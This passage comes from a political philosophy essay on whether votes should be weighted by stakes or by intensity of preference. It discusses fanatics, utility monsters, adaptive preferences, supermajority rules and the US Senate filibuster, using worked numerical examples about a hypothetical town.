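A voter's weight can also differ from her power. If one person has one vote and three others have two each, any two of those three form a majority, so the single vote never changes the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore make the weights proportional to stakes, and point out that weights are a reasonable measure of power in large electorates.

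### Who would measure the stakes?

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule because they value autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. Suppose A, B and C vote on three proposals. Each person wants a different proposal, which matters enormously to them and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses the decision that matters most to them. If votes are weighted by stakes, and each person's stake in their own proposal is greater than the other two people's combined, all three pass.

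Angell and Huseby don't aim to maximise autonomy, because maximising it could justify taking the vote away from a few people to give many others more control. They think this would violate equal moral worth.

They also object to using a theory of justice to set the weights, because citizens disagree about justice and should settle it together. Extra votes for disadvantaged people would not necessarily produce justice either. A poor voter might use them to elect a president whose policies make him poorer, which would give him even more votes at the next election.

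Another of their objections seems mistaken. They say that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a smaller stake to someone whose life plans depend on the decision than to someone slightly worse off than justice requires. But the theorem's formula normally gives a person a small weight if the decision barely changes his welfare, even if he is somewhat disadvantaged.

Under any version of the rule, somebody has to decide how much each person has at stake. If the town's residents choose the weights with one vote each, the 60 can reject any weights that would make them lose. If they use weighted votes, they already need a set of weights to choose one. If an official decides, the two sides will fight over who appoints her. Her estimate could also decide a close contest, since the 40 would win if she put their stakes at 1.6 times the supporters' and lose at 1.4 times.

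Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a general guide and admit that it would be hard to apply. Fixing broad categories long before anyone knows which proposals will come up could limit disputes over the weights. For example, a town could give everyone living within half a mile of a proposed industrial site three votes on it. This would make the weights harder to rig but less accurate, because a man about to move away would get as many votes as a parent of a child with asthma.

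Rough weights may be enough when some residents face eviction. But the town would still have to agree that leases are the right evidence, and the 60 have a reason to look for other evidence.

There is a similar difficulty with competence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use age to decide when children may vote, because people can defend that standard in public. They wouldn't grade the moral competence of adults above a minimum threshold, because no way of grading it would be publicly acceptable and a low grade would hurt people's sense of being recognised as equals. The same objections might apply to grading adults' stakes, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey could answer that it is not an insult to tell someone that a decision affects her less than it affects her neighbour.

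### Do unequal votes insult people?

John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they were better judges of public questions. Under his scheme, a person with one vote would learn that the state thought less of her judgement in general. If votes were weighted by stakes instead, a homeowner with one vote on rent control would learn only that tenants have more at stake in that decision, and she might have three votes on the next one. Similarly, a hospital patient with a sprained wrist doesn't think he is valued less because more urgent cases are treated first.

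Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that when stakes are obviously unequal, equal power rather than unequal power shows disrespect, because it subjects the people with the most to lose to the will of people with little at stake.

Still, the same group might keep getting the extra votes. If tenants have more at stake in housing, transport, schools and clinics, they will outweigh homeowners in almost every vote. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, warn that giving some people one vote and others two easily conveys that those with one are lesser citizens. That impression may remain even if officials explain that the extra votes reflect higher stakes, especially among people who think the officials got the stakes wrong.

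The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that considering people's interests equally means giving each person equal power over matters that a community can only decide together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this doesn't follow when stakes are unequal, because the larger stakes end up "buried under lesser stakes".

Christiano also argues, in a passage Bengtson and Nielsen quote, that people excluded from public discussion can see that nobody takes their interests seriously, and may infer that others regard them as having lower moral standing. He concludes that justice requires "equal respect for the judgment of each". This is a powerful argument against excluding people altogether, but a homeowner who has one vote while her tenant neighbour has three still gets a hearing.

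However, the appeal to judgement reveals a weakness in weighting votes by stakes. Suppose the town must decide whether to return land it took unjustly a century ago. The families now living there have far more at stake than most residents, but this doesn't make their opinion about what justice requires three times as valuable. Extra votes make more sense when people are voting for their own interests than when they are judging what is right.

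Niko Kolodny gives a different reason for equal votes. He thinks unequal power is part of what makes some people socially inferior to others, and that giving everyone an equal opportunity for influence helps prevent this. It is unclear how much inequality of power it takes to make someone inferior. In *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book of the same name, Wilson (2024) observes that it is still difficult to specify what social equality is. Bengtson and Nielsen imagine a country of five million voters in which one person, chosen at random, has two votes. It is hard to see how this would make the others that person's inferiors. American constitutional law doesn't require exact equality either. In *Malapportionment*, Wodak (2025) describes the Supreme Court's principle of one person, one vote as a broad requirement of rough equality.

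Kolodny's concern is more serious when the same people have extra votes on every issue, year after year. It is weaker when tenants have more votes on rents, farmers have more votes on a road through their fields, and everybody has one vote in the general election.

Another worry is that weighting by stakes would favour people with large holdings. Suppose a factory would earn an investor £2 million and take away land that ten poor families depend on for their way of life. Weights based on money would favour the investor, just as willingness to pay does. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the amount of money involved. Another £2 million may give a very rich person hardly any more control over her life. They also think that increasing someone's autonomy matters more if she has little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more interests,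 and therefore more influence overall, than some poor people.

Giving people voting power in proportion to their stakes remains worrying if the wrong people measure those stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that property qualifications for voting once rested partly on a kind of proportionality, since their defenders claimed that only taxpayers had a stake in politics.

### Stakes, feelings and vote budgets

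Weighting votes by stakes differs from weighting them by felt intensity, and from giving each person an equal budget of votes to spread across issues, which Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014. Suppose the town votes on its usual measure and one other, and each resident divides a budget of four votes between them in proportion to their stakes. The results on the usual measure would be as follows.

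| Rule | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 60 | 40 |
| Votes weighted by stakes | 60 | 120 |
| Votes weighted by felt intensity, if opponents don't realise how much they would lose and feel it as 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal budgets, if supporters have 3 at stake on the other measure and opponents have 1 | 60 | 120 |
| Equal budgets, if supporters have 1 at stake on the other measure and opponents have 3 | 120 | 80 |

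Like relative utilitarianism, equal vote budgets ignore differences in people's total stakes. If every supporter has 1 at stake on each of two measures and every opponent has 3, everyone splits their votes evenly and the larger group wins.

Angell and Huseby find a stranger result in Goodin and Tanasoca's version, which tries to equalise each person's power over the world. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden. Both fall in love with someone in Australia and gain the same interest in its border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert has already used more of his share of power, so his vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism" because it equalises votes regardless of what the votes do for people's lives.

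The dispute over who measures stakes applies most directly to weighting votes by stakes. When voters have a budget of votes, they decide where their votes matter most, so no official has to rank their interests. Weighting by felt intensity depends either on voters' reports, which they can exaggerate, or on actions that require sacrifice, which are harder for some people than for others.

The charge of insult applies to any rule under which an authority gives one resident more votes than another. It is much weaker against equal budgets, because a resident who casts only one vote on rents has chosen to save the other three for something else. Neither budgets nor felt intensity reflects the loss to the woman who doesn't know that her clinic will close. She won't spend votes on an issue that seems unimportant to her, but a council that weights by stakes can still count her loss.

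Weighting votes by felt intensity gives extra votes to someone who cares fiercely about how other people live, and a system that gives each voter a budget of votes lets him concentrate his on that one issue. Weighting by what people have at stake gives him no extra weight for the strength of his feelings, unless the council counts those feelings as part of his interests.

### Weighing claims before the vote

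Tanasoca (2025) has since proposed another way to take stakes into account. In *Proportionality in its place*, citizens keep one vote each but weigh everyone's claims before deciding how to use it. As a claim-maker, each citizen tells others what she wants the group to decide and how the decision would affect her. As an adjudicator, she considers all the claims, including her own, and weighs each in proportion to how much the decision would affect the person who made the claim.

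If all the town's residents did this, they would compare the supporters' 60 units with the opponents' 120 and reject the measure unanimously. If only 11 of the 60 supporters changed their votes, the measure would still fail, 51 to 49.

This avoids the insult, because every ballot counts the same and no official has to publish a list of weights. It also lets voters distinguish a claim about someone's interests from an opinion about justice, which they can't do with a fixed weight. The families on the disputed land could explain what losing their homes would mean, and everyone would take that into account without treating the families as better judges of who owns the land.

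But the 40 would depend on the goodwill of the people they need protection from. If 50 or more of the supporters vote for their own benefit, the measure can't lose. Even conscientious supporters may never hear from the tenants, or may underestimate losses they have never experienced. The dispute about measurement also remains, because each voter makes her own estimate and nobody can force a biased voter to correct it, although no single mistake decides the result for everyone.

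### Do equal votes require majority rule?

John Rawls, a leading defender of equal liberty, did not treat equal votes as a fundamental requirement of justice. Li (2022) calls his conclusion "at best agnostic", and Estlund argues in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that Rawls took this position deliberately. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats one person, one vote as a presumption that can be defeated by showing that the people with fewer votes would accept the inequality because it better protects their other liberties. *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* likewise tries to explain the intuition that unequal power needs special justification.

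Rawls was discussing Mill's proposal of extra votes for competence, but his test can also apply to extra votes for stakes. The 60 supporters might accept fewer votes now if the same rule would protect their own basic liberties when those were under threat, but they would have little reason to accept fewer votes just to make someone else's commute slightly shorter. Estlund doesn't conclude that any country should adopt plural voting. He notes that people might resist it intensely and that those in power might abuse it. He also explains why Rawls and Mill both rejected extra votes for wealth, which would add to the power rich people already have.

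Equal votes don't guarantee that the majority wins. Saunders uses lottery voting, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, to show that political equality and majority rule are separate ideas.

In one of Saunders's examples, three quarters of a society always want the cheaper option and one quarter always want the more beautiful one. Over four decisions, the smaller group wins nothing under majority rule. On average, it would win two decisions by coin toss, which seems too many for a quarter of the population, and one by lottery voting. To keep extremists from winning, Saunders would let courts block unjust options, and he suggests an option might need at least 10% of the vote to enter the draw.

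Lottery voting also works with unequal votes. If each of the town's 40 opponents has three ballots instead of one, they hold 120 of the 180 ballots, and their chance of winning rises from 40% to two thirds. Majority rule changes total welfare by −60. The expected change is −36 under a lottery with equal ballots, −20 under a lottery with weighted ballots, and zero if the weighted majority wins outright. Even the equal lottery therefore gives the minority some protection, and it does so without measuring anyone's stakes.

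Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, questions a different assumption, that equality requires only an equal opportunity to influence decisions. From 1962 to 1983, Australia gave its First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from the duty to enrol that applied to everyone else. Overall turnout was about 95%, and many accounts say First Nations turnout was much lower. Wodak argues that the policy made First Nations citizens less equal because it aimed to reduce their actual influence, even though it left their opportunities intact.

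Brighouse argued in 1996 that there is nothing wrong if an enthusiast for politics has more influence than someone who would rather do something else. Wodak replies that poverty and neglect often cause political apathy, so treating it as a free choice can make an existing injustice worse. He concludes that a state should treat citizens as equal co-authors of the law. It must not try to make some of them less likely to take part, and it must sometimes encourage those who would otherwise stay silent.

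This puts Wodak in conflict with anyone who hopes that low turnout will protect intense minorities. If most of the town's 60 supporters stay home and the 40 opponents win, Brighouse and Fleurbaey can welcome the result as close to what proportional votes would have produced. Wodak favours compulsory voting, which would reverse it. His Australian case doesn't settle the disagreement, because First Nations citizens had no less at stake than other Australians, so a supporter of proportional influence would condemn the policy too.

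Bengtson and Nielsen reject equality as the basic standard and argue that everyone should have enough of a say. They point out that everyone has an equal say if nobody has a vote, but that this is clearly worse than everyone having one vote. They also compare a country where one person has two votes and everyone else has one with a country where one person has one vote and everyone else has two. The second seems worse, even though the gap is one vote in both, because the person with one vote may not have enough of a say.

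Bengtson and Nielsen still think their standard supports one person, one vote. The value of a vote depends on how many votes other people have, just as the value of a degree in the job market depends on other applicants' degrees. When two people divide a cake by weighted vote, the one with 49% of the voting power is as helpless as one with 1%. They conclude that unequal voting power leaves somebody with too little, and that greater well-being can't make up for it.

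The cake example shows less about large electorates, where a tenant with three votes among thousands can't dictate to anyone. Equal votes can also leave people without enough influence. Bengtson and Nielsen themselves consider a country where the only member of a persistent minority has two votes and everyone else has one. They doubt that even this gives him enough of a say, because the others can still outvote him every time.

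## Does counting strong preferences reward fanatics?

A rule that lets 40 residents win because they care three times as much will also let them win when what they want is to control everyone else. Suppose the town's 60 hold an open-air religious service every week, and the 40 are zealots who think it wicked and want it banned. Each of the 60 would lose 1 unit of welfare from the ban, and each zealot would gain 3. Under majority rule, the ban would fail by 60 votes to 40. But it would raise total welfare by 120 − 60 = 60, so it would pass under a rule that counted intensity.

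The objection that counting intensity rewards fanatics combines three claims. The first is that some strong preferences are wicked and deserve no weight. The second is that some people may gain so much from whatever they get that counting intensity would give them everything. The third is that rewarding strong feelings may produce more of them.

### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to accept the same judgement in the other person's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives Hare's example of a creditor who wants to imprison his debtor but also owes money himself. If he says that creditors ought to imprison people who can't pay, he must accept that his own creditor should imprison him, and most people would withdraw the judgement rather than accept that.

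In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) describes a fanatic as someone who cares so much about an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it along with everyone else's. Hare's main example is a Nazi who sincerely says that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish.

In a later essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Hare tried to deal with this man by treating an ideal as one more desire. Someone making a moral decision must give his own ideals no more weight than other people's equally strong desires. The fanatic then gets his way only if his desire outweighs all the suffering it would cause, and Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi wanted anything that much. He argued similarly that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that the sadist can often find a substitute or a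 cure, and that letting him proceed would have enormous side effects.

This reply works for the case of the zealots above only if we change the numbers. People who lose their freedom of worship probably lose more than 1 unit each. If they each lose 3, the ban lowers total welfare by 60.

But Hare's reply gets weaker the more the persecutors outnumber their victims. Suppose 990 residents would each gain one unit of welfare from keeping a family of ten out of the public swimming pool. The exclusion raises total welfare if each family member loses less than 99 units, and none of the 990 has to be a fanatic. Majority rule wouldn't protect the family either, since they would lose the vote 990 to 10. The case counts against adding up preferences of every kind, strong or weak, but gives no reason to return to majority rule.

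The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) identifies a different gap in Hare's argument. A Nazi can admit that he would desperately oppose the genocide if he were Jewish. It doesn't follow that he now wants anyone to respect the wishes he would have in that case, and he may dismiss them as misguided. So Hare may never persuade the fanatic. A town council has an easier task, because it only has to decide how much weight to give the fanatic's preferences.

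Fanatics are also a problem for anyone who hopes to measure the intensity of preferences by what people will sacrifice. Harsanyi, whose essay appears in the same collection, thought society should give priority to desires for which people will take large risks. His example is someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university. The risk is good evidence of how much he wants an education, but a suicide bomber gives equally good evidence of how much he wants his cause to win. Demanding sacrifice can expose people who only pretend to care, but it doesn't screen out fanatics, because their preferences really are strong.

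### The utility monster

The utility monster in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gains more from everything than other people lose by giving it up, and its desires need not be wicked. Suppose a town has 100 boxes of food for 100 residents, one of them the monster. The other 99 each get 1 unit of welfare from their first box and less from each further one. The monster gets 2 units from every box, however many it already has. Equal shares produce 99 + 2 = 101 units, while giving the monster everything produces 200. A town that maximised total welfare would therefore let the other 99 starve.

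Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine such a creature. To outweigh the misery of billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life we know. If we picture a much less happy creature, our horror at the sacrifice is weak evidence about the case as described.

The monster doesn't have to be happy, though. It gets each box because it would gain more from that box than anyone else would. If we subtract 1,000 from its welfare, it becomes the most miserable creature in town, but total welfare is still highest when it gets everything.

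In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell develops a case of this kind. He thinks there may be a limit to how good one life can be, but no plausible limit to how much suffering can add up. So he imagines a being who cannot die and is in agony at every moment. Any resource that would spare an ordinary person a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should have them all. He finds it much less obvious that other people must give up what they already have, or die, for the being's sake, but he is willing to defend that too.

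This makes it risky to deal with the monster by limiting how much any one person can count. In another of Chappell's examples, one person has a welfare of −220 and nine others have −200. Each of ten units of aid can relieve either 2 points of the worst-off person's suffering or 1 point of anyone else's. Giving the worst-off person all ten units relieves 20 points and leaves everyone at −200, while giving each person one unit relieves only 11 points.

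Relative utilitarianism puts everyone on the same 0 to 1 scale. The worst-off person's scale covers 20 points of suffering and each other person's covers 10, so one unit of aid moves anybody a tenth of the way up. Every way of dividing the aid then has the same total. This stops the monster from taking everything, but it also removes the only reason to favor the person in the worst pain.

Real people differ less dramatically in how strongly they feel their desires. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 5 of John Hare's The Moral Gap* reports an argument by John Hare, R. M. Hare's son. He divides people into "Triggers", who feel all their desires very intensely, and "Eeyores", who feel theirs less strongly but know roughly how much each matters to their lives. He argues that weighting desires by felt strength unfairly favours the Triggers. Using an equal scale for everyone would correct this,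 but it would give too little weight to the desires of anyone who really is in agony.

### Does rewarding strong feelings produce more of them?

John Hare adds that the principle encourages people to have as many strong desires as possible. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar worry about quadratic voting in *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015). Advocates of quadratic voting had used same-sex marriage as their example of an issue on which an intense minority could buy enough votes to win. Cowen supported same-sex marriage, but he asked whether they would ever have opened with the anti-abortion movement instead.

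Cowen fears intense minorities more than he sympathizes with them. He expects that if such groups could buy their way to power, even at a steep price, they would find it easier to recruit members and raise money. He also thinks we should judge a voting rule by the preferences it encourages, rather than treat people's current preferences as fixed. A group that needs a majority has to persuade people, which favours moderates. He points to the Nordic countries, where he sees subtle social pressures that discourage extremism. He grants that extremists have also made America more innovative, sometimes for the better.

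Posner, in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, answers that the present system drives minorities to disruption. Those who can't win votes turn to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience to get attention by making life miserable for the majority. Under quadratic voting they could pay instead, and the majority would receive part of the money. Posner doubts that they would stop trying to persuade people, because extra votes quickly become expensive. He responds to the idea that the rule would turn moderates into extremists by saying that there are no good theories of how preferences change. He thinks people who always lose are as likely to give up on the political system as to drop their views.

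The price of votes gives some support to both men. A group of 100 people who cast 10 votes each pays 100 × 10² = 10,000 dollars for 1,000 votes. If the group grows to 1,000 people who cast one vote each, the same 1,000 votes cost only 1,000 dollars. Quadratic voting therefore gives an intense group a strong reason to recruit, as Cowen feared. The votes cost the same whether the group wins over moderates with good arguments, as Posner expects, or frightens them into joining.

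Neither offers evidence about how people behave under such a rule. Cowen's Nordic comparison is weak support for his view, because those countries elect their parliaments by proportional representation. That gives small parties with intense supporters a route to power that they lack in the United States, yet Cowen regards the Nordic countries as less extreme.

### Excluding preferences by their content

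The 40 zealots and the 40 tenants who would lose their homes have equally strong preferences, so any rule that considers only strength must treat the two groups alike. Several philosophers have therefore proposed looking at what the preference is for. The table applies this proposal to three versions of the town. In every version, each of the 40 has a preference of strength 3 and each of the 60 has a preference of strength 1. Each cell gives the weight of the 40 followed by the weight of the 60. In the last version, only 10 of the 40 would lose their homes, and the other 30 are neighbours outraged on their behalf.

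| Rule | 40 tenants | 40 zealots | 10 tenants and 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Felt intensity | 120 to 60 | 120 to 60 | 120 to 60 |
| Felt intensity, but nobody counts for more than 1 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Felt intensity, without external preferences | 120 to 60 | 0 to 60 | 30 to 60 |

The last row follows a proposal by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). An external preference is about what other people should have or do, rather than about one's own life. Dworkin argued that counting such preferences amounts to counting some people twice. If residents who never swim want a pool because they admire athletes, counting their support gives every swimmer's interest extra weight, and if they oppose the pool because they despise swimmers, counting their opposition reduces that weight.

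Sen and Williams give an example in which the external preference is the stronger one. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. Sen and Williams deny that this makes the second desire morally more important, because what she reads is her business. They suggest that perhaps something matters only if somebody wants it, but that how much it matters is a separate question. This would give desires some role without letting the strongest win.

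The exclusion solves the problem of the zealots by removing their 120 units, but it also removes the neighbours' preferences. Dworkin could say that this is correct, since the total already includes the tenants' losses and the neighbours lose nothing when someone else is evicted. That is reasonable if the council is only adding up harm. But the neighbours are objecting to an injustice, and a rule that excludes their preferences would also have excluded those of every white abolitionist in the United States. The exclusion is hardest to defend when the people at risk cannot vote, because only other people's votes can then count in their favour.

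External and personal preferences are also hard to separate. A zealot who objects to another faith's hymns can present this as a personal preference by saying that they keep him awake. Dworkin recognised that prejudice can produce preferences that look personal, as when a white student wants white classmates because he will enjoy their company more.

Harsanyi preferred to exclude desires by motive. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. He therefore left out desires based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", but still counted the person's other desires. The neighbours' desires would still count, because they are moved by sympathy.

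Excluding antisocial desires requires a test for identifying them, and Sen and Williams ask what that test would be. It can't exclude every desire whose satisfaction frustrates someone else, because competing for a job would then be antisocial. It also can't exclude every objection to other people's preferences, because that would exclude Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that he is relying on a moral judgement. Harsanyi more or less admits this in a footnote, where he says that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward.

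Resentment is a doubtful item on Harsanyi's list, because the resentment of people who have been treated unjustly is very different from a rich man's resentment of his neighbour's bigger boat. Behaviour doesn't always reveal the difference. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments in which people give up something of their own just to make others worse off. It distinguishes this from punishing someone who has broken a social norm, but in both cases a person gives something up to hurt someone else. And some zealots are not malicious. If the 40 want to ban the service because they sincerely hope to save 60 souls from hell, they are acting out of concern for others, and Harsanyi would need some other reason to discount their preferences.

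Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" takes a less intrusive approach, in which no official has to inspect anyone's motives. Goodin thought that public debate could filter out many objectionable preferences, because people who have to defend a demand in front of others tend to hold back their meaner reasons and offer ones that others might accept. Clever bigots are a hard case for this approach, since they can hide their motives. The zealots may learn to talk about noise, parking and public safety and get their ban, while a tenant who isn't used to public speaking may say only that she hates her landlord.

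John Rawls would have set strong feelings aside rather than filter them. In *A Theory of Justice*, he answers the complaint that majority rule ignores intensity by saying that, on questions of justice, legislators should try to make the law more just and not go by how strongly people feel. Nobody's opinion should get extra weight because he holds it more confidently or warns that defeat will make him very unhappy. Since freedom of worship is a matter of justice, the zealots' feelings would not count. Nor would the tenants', but the tenants could still argue that taking away their homes is unjust.

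I find this the most convincing answer to the fanatic, but it covers only part of politics. It doesn't settle how to decide about a park or the colour of the buses, where justice may not be at issue and strength of preference seems relevant. People also disagree about which questions are matters of justice, and the zealots are certain to say that stopping the service is one.

### Votes from people with little at stake

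Even when nobody is a fanatic, a rule that lets people cast more votes on issues they care more about shifts influence between voters. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, argues that disinterested voters lose influence. These are people with no large material or ideological stake in the issue, though they may be well informed and have opinions about it. He points out that we choose jurors and judges because they have nothing to gain, and that voters in that position can also contribute impartial judgement.

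His example is a state referendum on taxing e-cigarettes and spending the money on health programmes. Vapers, shops and libertarians oppose the tax, while parents of teenagers, doctors and health campaigners support it. Most voters belong to none of these groups. The ballot has nine other questions, and each voter has ten credits to divide among all ten questions.

Jeffers gives no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose that among 100 voters, 12 have a strong interest in defeating the tax and 8 in passing it. Of the other 80, 48 are mildly in favour and 32 mildly against. With one vote each, the tax passes by 56 to 44. Now suppose they vote with credits. Every interested voter spends six on this question, while a quarter of the others on each side spend one and the rest spend none. The tax then fails by 80 to 60, and the disinterested voters' share of the total falls from 80%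 to 14%.

Jeffers thinks that giving disinterested voters less influence would remove three benefits. These voters are more likely to consider costs that are large in total but small for each person, such as breathing other people's vapour. They can be persuaded by appeals on behalf of those who can't vote, including children, immigrants, prisoners and future generations. They also restrain whoever drafts the proposal, because a measure that needs their support can't be written entirely for one faction.

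The size of the effect depends heavily on how credits convert into votes. Jeffers assumes that every credit buys the same amount of influence, which gives people a reason to concentrate their credits on one question. Under quadratic pricing, voters do best by casting votes in proportion to how much they care, so weak preferences still produce some votes. If interested voters care five times as much about this question as disinterested voters do, and each disinterested voter cares just as strongly about a different question, the tax fails by only 92 to 88. Disinterested voters cast 44% of the votes, about three times their share under the simpler scheme.

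His three functions also mix information about voters' interests with their moral judgements. Someone who dislikes walking through vapour has a small interest of her own, and a good measure of intensity would include it. A system of credits instead puts at risk moral judgements, such as an unaffected voter's view that the tax is unfair to smokers.

Ordinary elections also lose some impartial voters, since people with little at stake often stay home. Jeffers acknowledges that his argument has not been tested, and that disinterested voters may know too little for their impartiality to help. He expects voting credits to improve decisions when outsiders suffer little harm, everyone affected can vote, and the interested groups are about equally strong.

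### Do people who care more know more?

Supporters of vote credits, including Posner and Weyl, have argued that people with intense preferences also tend to know more about the issue. If so, giving them more votes would improve decisions. Jeffers agrees that people with intense preferences have a stronger reason to look for information, but expects them to look for information that suits them. He thinks disinterested voters are more likely to be uninformed and interested voters more likely to be misinformed. The difference matters because uninformed people are more likely than misinformed people to change their beliefs when they see a correction, according to a 2020 study by Li and Wagner that he cites. The study doesn't show that people who care more are more often misinformed.

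In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues published surveys of more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany about genetically modified food. The more strongly people opposed it, the lower they scored on a test of scientific knowledge and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers didn't find the same pattern for climate change, so the pattern may not be general.

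The test was also about science. A smoker may know little chemistry but a great deal about how hard it is to quit, and a tenant knows well what she would lose by moving. People who care intensely often know best how a decision would affect them, but that doesn't make them good judges of how it would affect everyone else.

### People who want too little

A rule based on felt intensity can go wrong when people want too little, as well as when fanatics want too much. Sen and Williams observe that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. In the same collection, the philosopher Jon Elster compares such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't feel deprived, so keeping the grapes from him doesn't count as a loss in a calculation based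 on his wants.

Suppose the 40 live in damp flats, and repairs would make each of them 3 units better off at a cost of 1 to each of the 60. The repairs would raise total welfare by 60. But if years of refusals have left the tenants wanting repairs only a third as much, their felt intensity totals 40 against the majority's 60, and they lose. Longer neglect would make their preferences count for even less.

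Sen found an example in a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. 48.5% of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought that women in the widows' position had learned not to see their own poor health as something to complain about.

Elster discusses a similar result from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army in the Second World War. Soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotions had raised their hopes too high. Elster suggests that men with a realistic chance of promotion may have stopped talking themselves out of wanting it. On either explanation, a rule that gave weight to frustration would have favoured the soldiers with the better prospects.

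Some people's wants have shrunk without their noticing, but it would be a mistake to correct for this by giving every modest preference extra weight. Elster distinguishes these people from those who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Others have modest preferences because they tried the alternative and didn't like it.

Elster distinguishes learning from resignation by asking whether the change in preference would reverse. Take a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city. If he moves, comes to prefer city life, and still prefers it after returning to the farm, he has probably learned something, and his new preference deserves more weight than his old one. If he comes to prefer wherever he happens to be living, his preferences aren't evidence of where he would be better off. The council could repair a few of the flats and ask those tenants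 again after a winter. If they now want the repairs badly but would stop caring after another year of damp, the council would do better to rely on their doctor's opinion than on their preferences.

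## Can rights and supermajorities protect intense minorities instead?

A town could identify once, in advance, which kinds of decision usually hurt the losers most, and make it hard or impossible for a bare majority to take them. It would then not have to work out how strongly people feel about each decision. Eviction, for example, nearly always hurts a tenant more than it benefits anyone else, so the town's charter might require two thirds of the vote for any measure that evicts people, or give tenants a right to stay.

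Neither arrangement requires asking a tenant how much she cares, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. A tenant who has learned to expect little gets the same protection as one who shouts at every meeting. But a broad category also protects the tenant who was about to move out anyway.

### What a two-thirds rule assumes

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes, to change the status quo. By the break-even formula, two thirds is the right threshold when each loser loses twice what each winner gains. If each winner gains 1 unit and each loser loses 2, a change supported by 67 of 100 voters raises total welfare by 67 − 66 = 1 unit, while one supported by 66 lowers it by 68 − 66 = 2 units.

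At other ratios the rule can go badly wrong.

| Measure | Vote | Effect on total welfare | Majority rule | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction: 60 gain 1, 40 lose 3 | 60 to 40 | −60 | Passes | Fails |
| Eviction: 70 gain 1, 30 lose 3 | 70 to 30 | −20 | Passes | Passes |
| Repairs: 40 gain 3, 60 lose 1 | 40 to 60 | +60 | Fails | Fails |
| Repairs: 60 gain 3, 40 lose 1 | 60 to 40 | +140 | Passes | Fails |

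The higher threshold saves 40 tenants from eviction but not 30. According to *Voting Squared*, a minority of 32% can't protect itself under a two-thirds rule, while one of 34% can block a good law until somebody pays it off. The higher threshold also doesn't help a minority of tenants who need repairs, and even a majority of them loses if it falls short of the threshold.

The rule protects whoever likes things as they are. If the council reversed the default for repairs, so that they went ahead unless 67 residents voted to stop them, the 40 tenants would win. But somebody has to choose the default for each kind of decision. Letting a third of the voters change anything wouldn't work either, because 40 residents could order the repairs one day and the other 60 could cancel them the next.

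### The filibuster and civil rights

In the United States Senate, a minority can keep a bill from a vote by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. Overcoming a filibuster took two thirds of senators until the 1970s and now takes three fifths (Michigan Public, 2026).

For decades, senators used the filibuster mainly against civil rights bills. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, and southern senators blocked it by prolonging debate. In 1964 they held off a vote on the Civil Rights Act for 60 days, according to the news site Democracy Docket, before the Senate voted to end debate. The eleven states of the old Confederacy elected only 22 senators, so when every senator voted, they needed 12 allies to reach the 34 votes that could keep a debate going.

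The filibuster appeared to solve the intensity problem for white southerners, but it did nothing for Black Americans, who needed the law to change. Black Americans were also only about a tenth of the population, so even if the law had already treated them equally, they could not have blocked a bill without allies.

The same rule can help people whom a new law threatens. In 2026 President Trump wanted Senate Republicans to set the filibuster aside and pass the SAVE America Act, which would make people prove their citizenship when registering to vote. Democracy Docket's *Thune rejects Trump’s calls to nix the filibuster and Senate recess* reports that their leader, John Thune, refused. Opponents say the bill would keep eligible citizens without the right papers from voting. If they are correct, the filibuster was protecting people with a great deal to lose.

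### The cost of agreement

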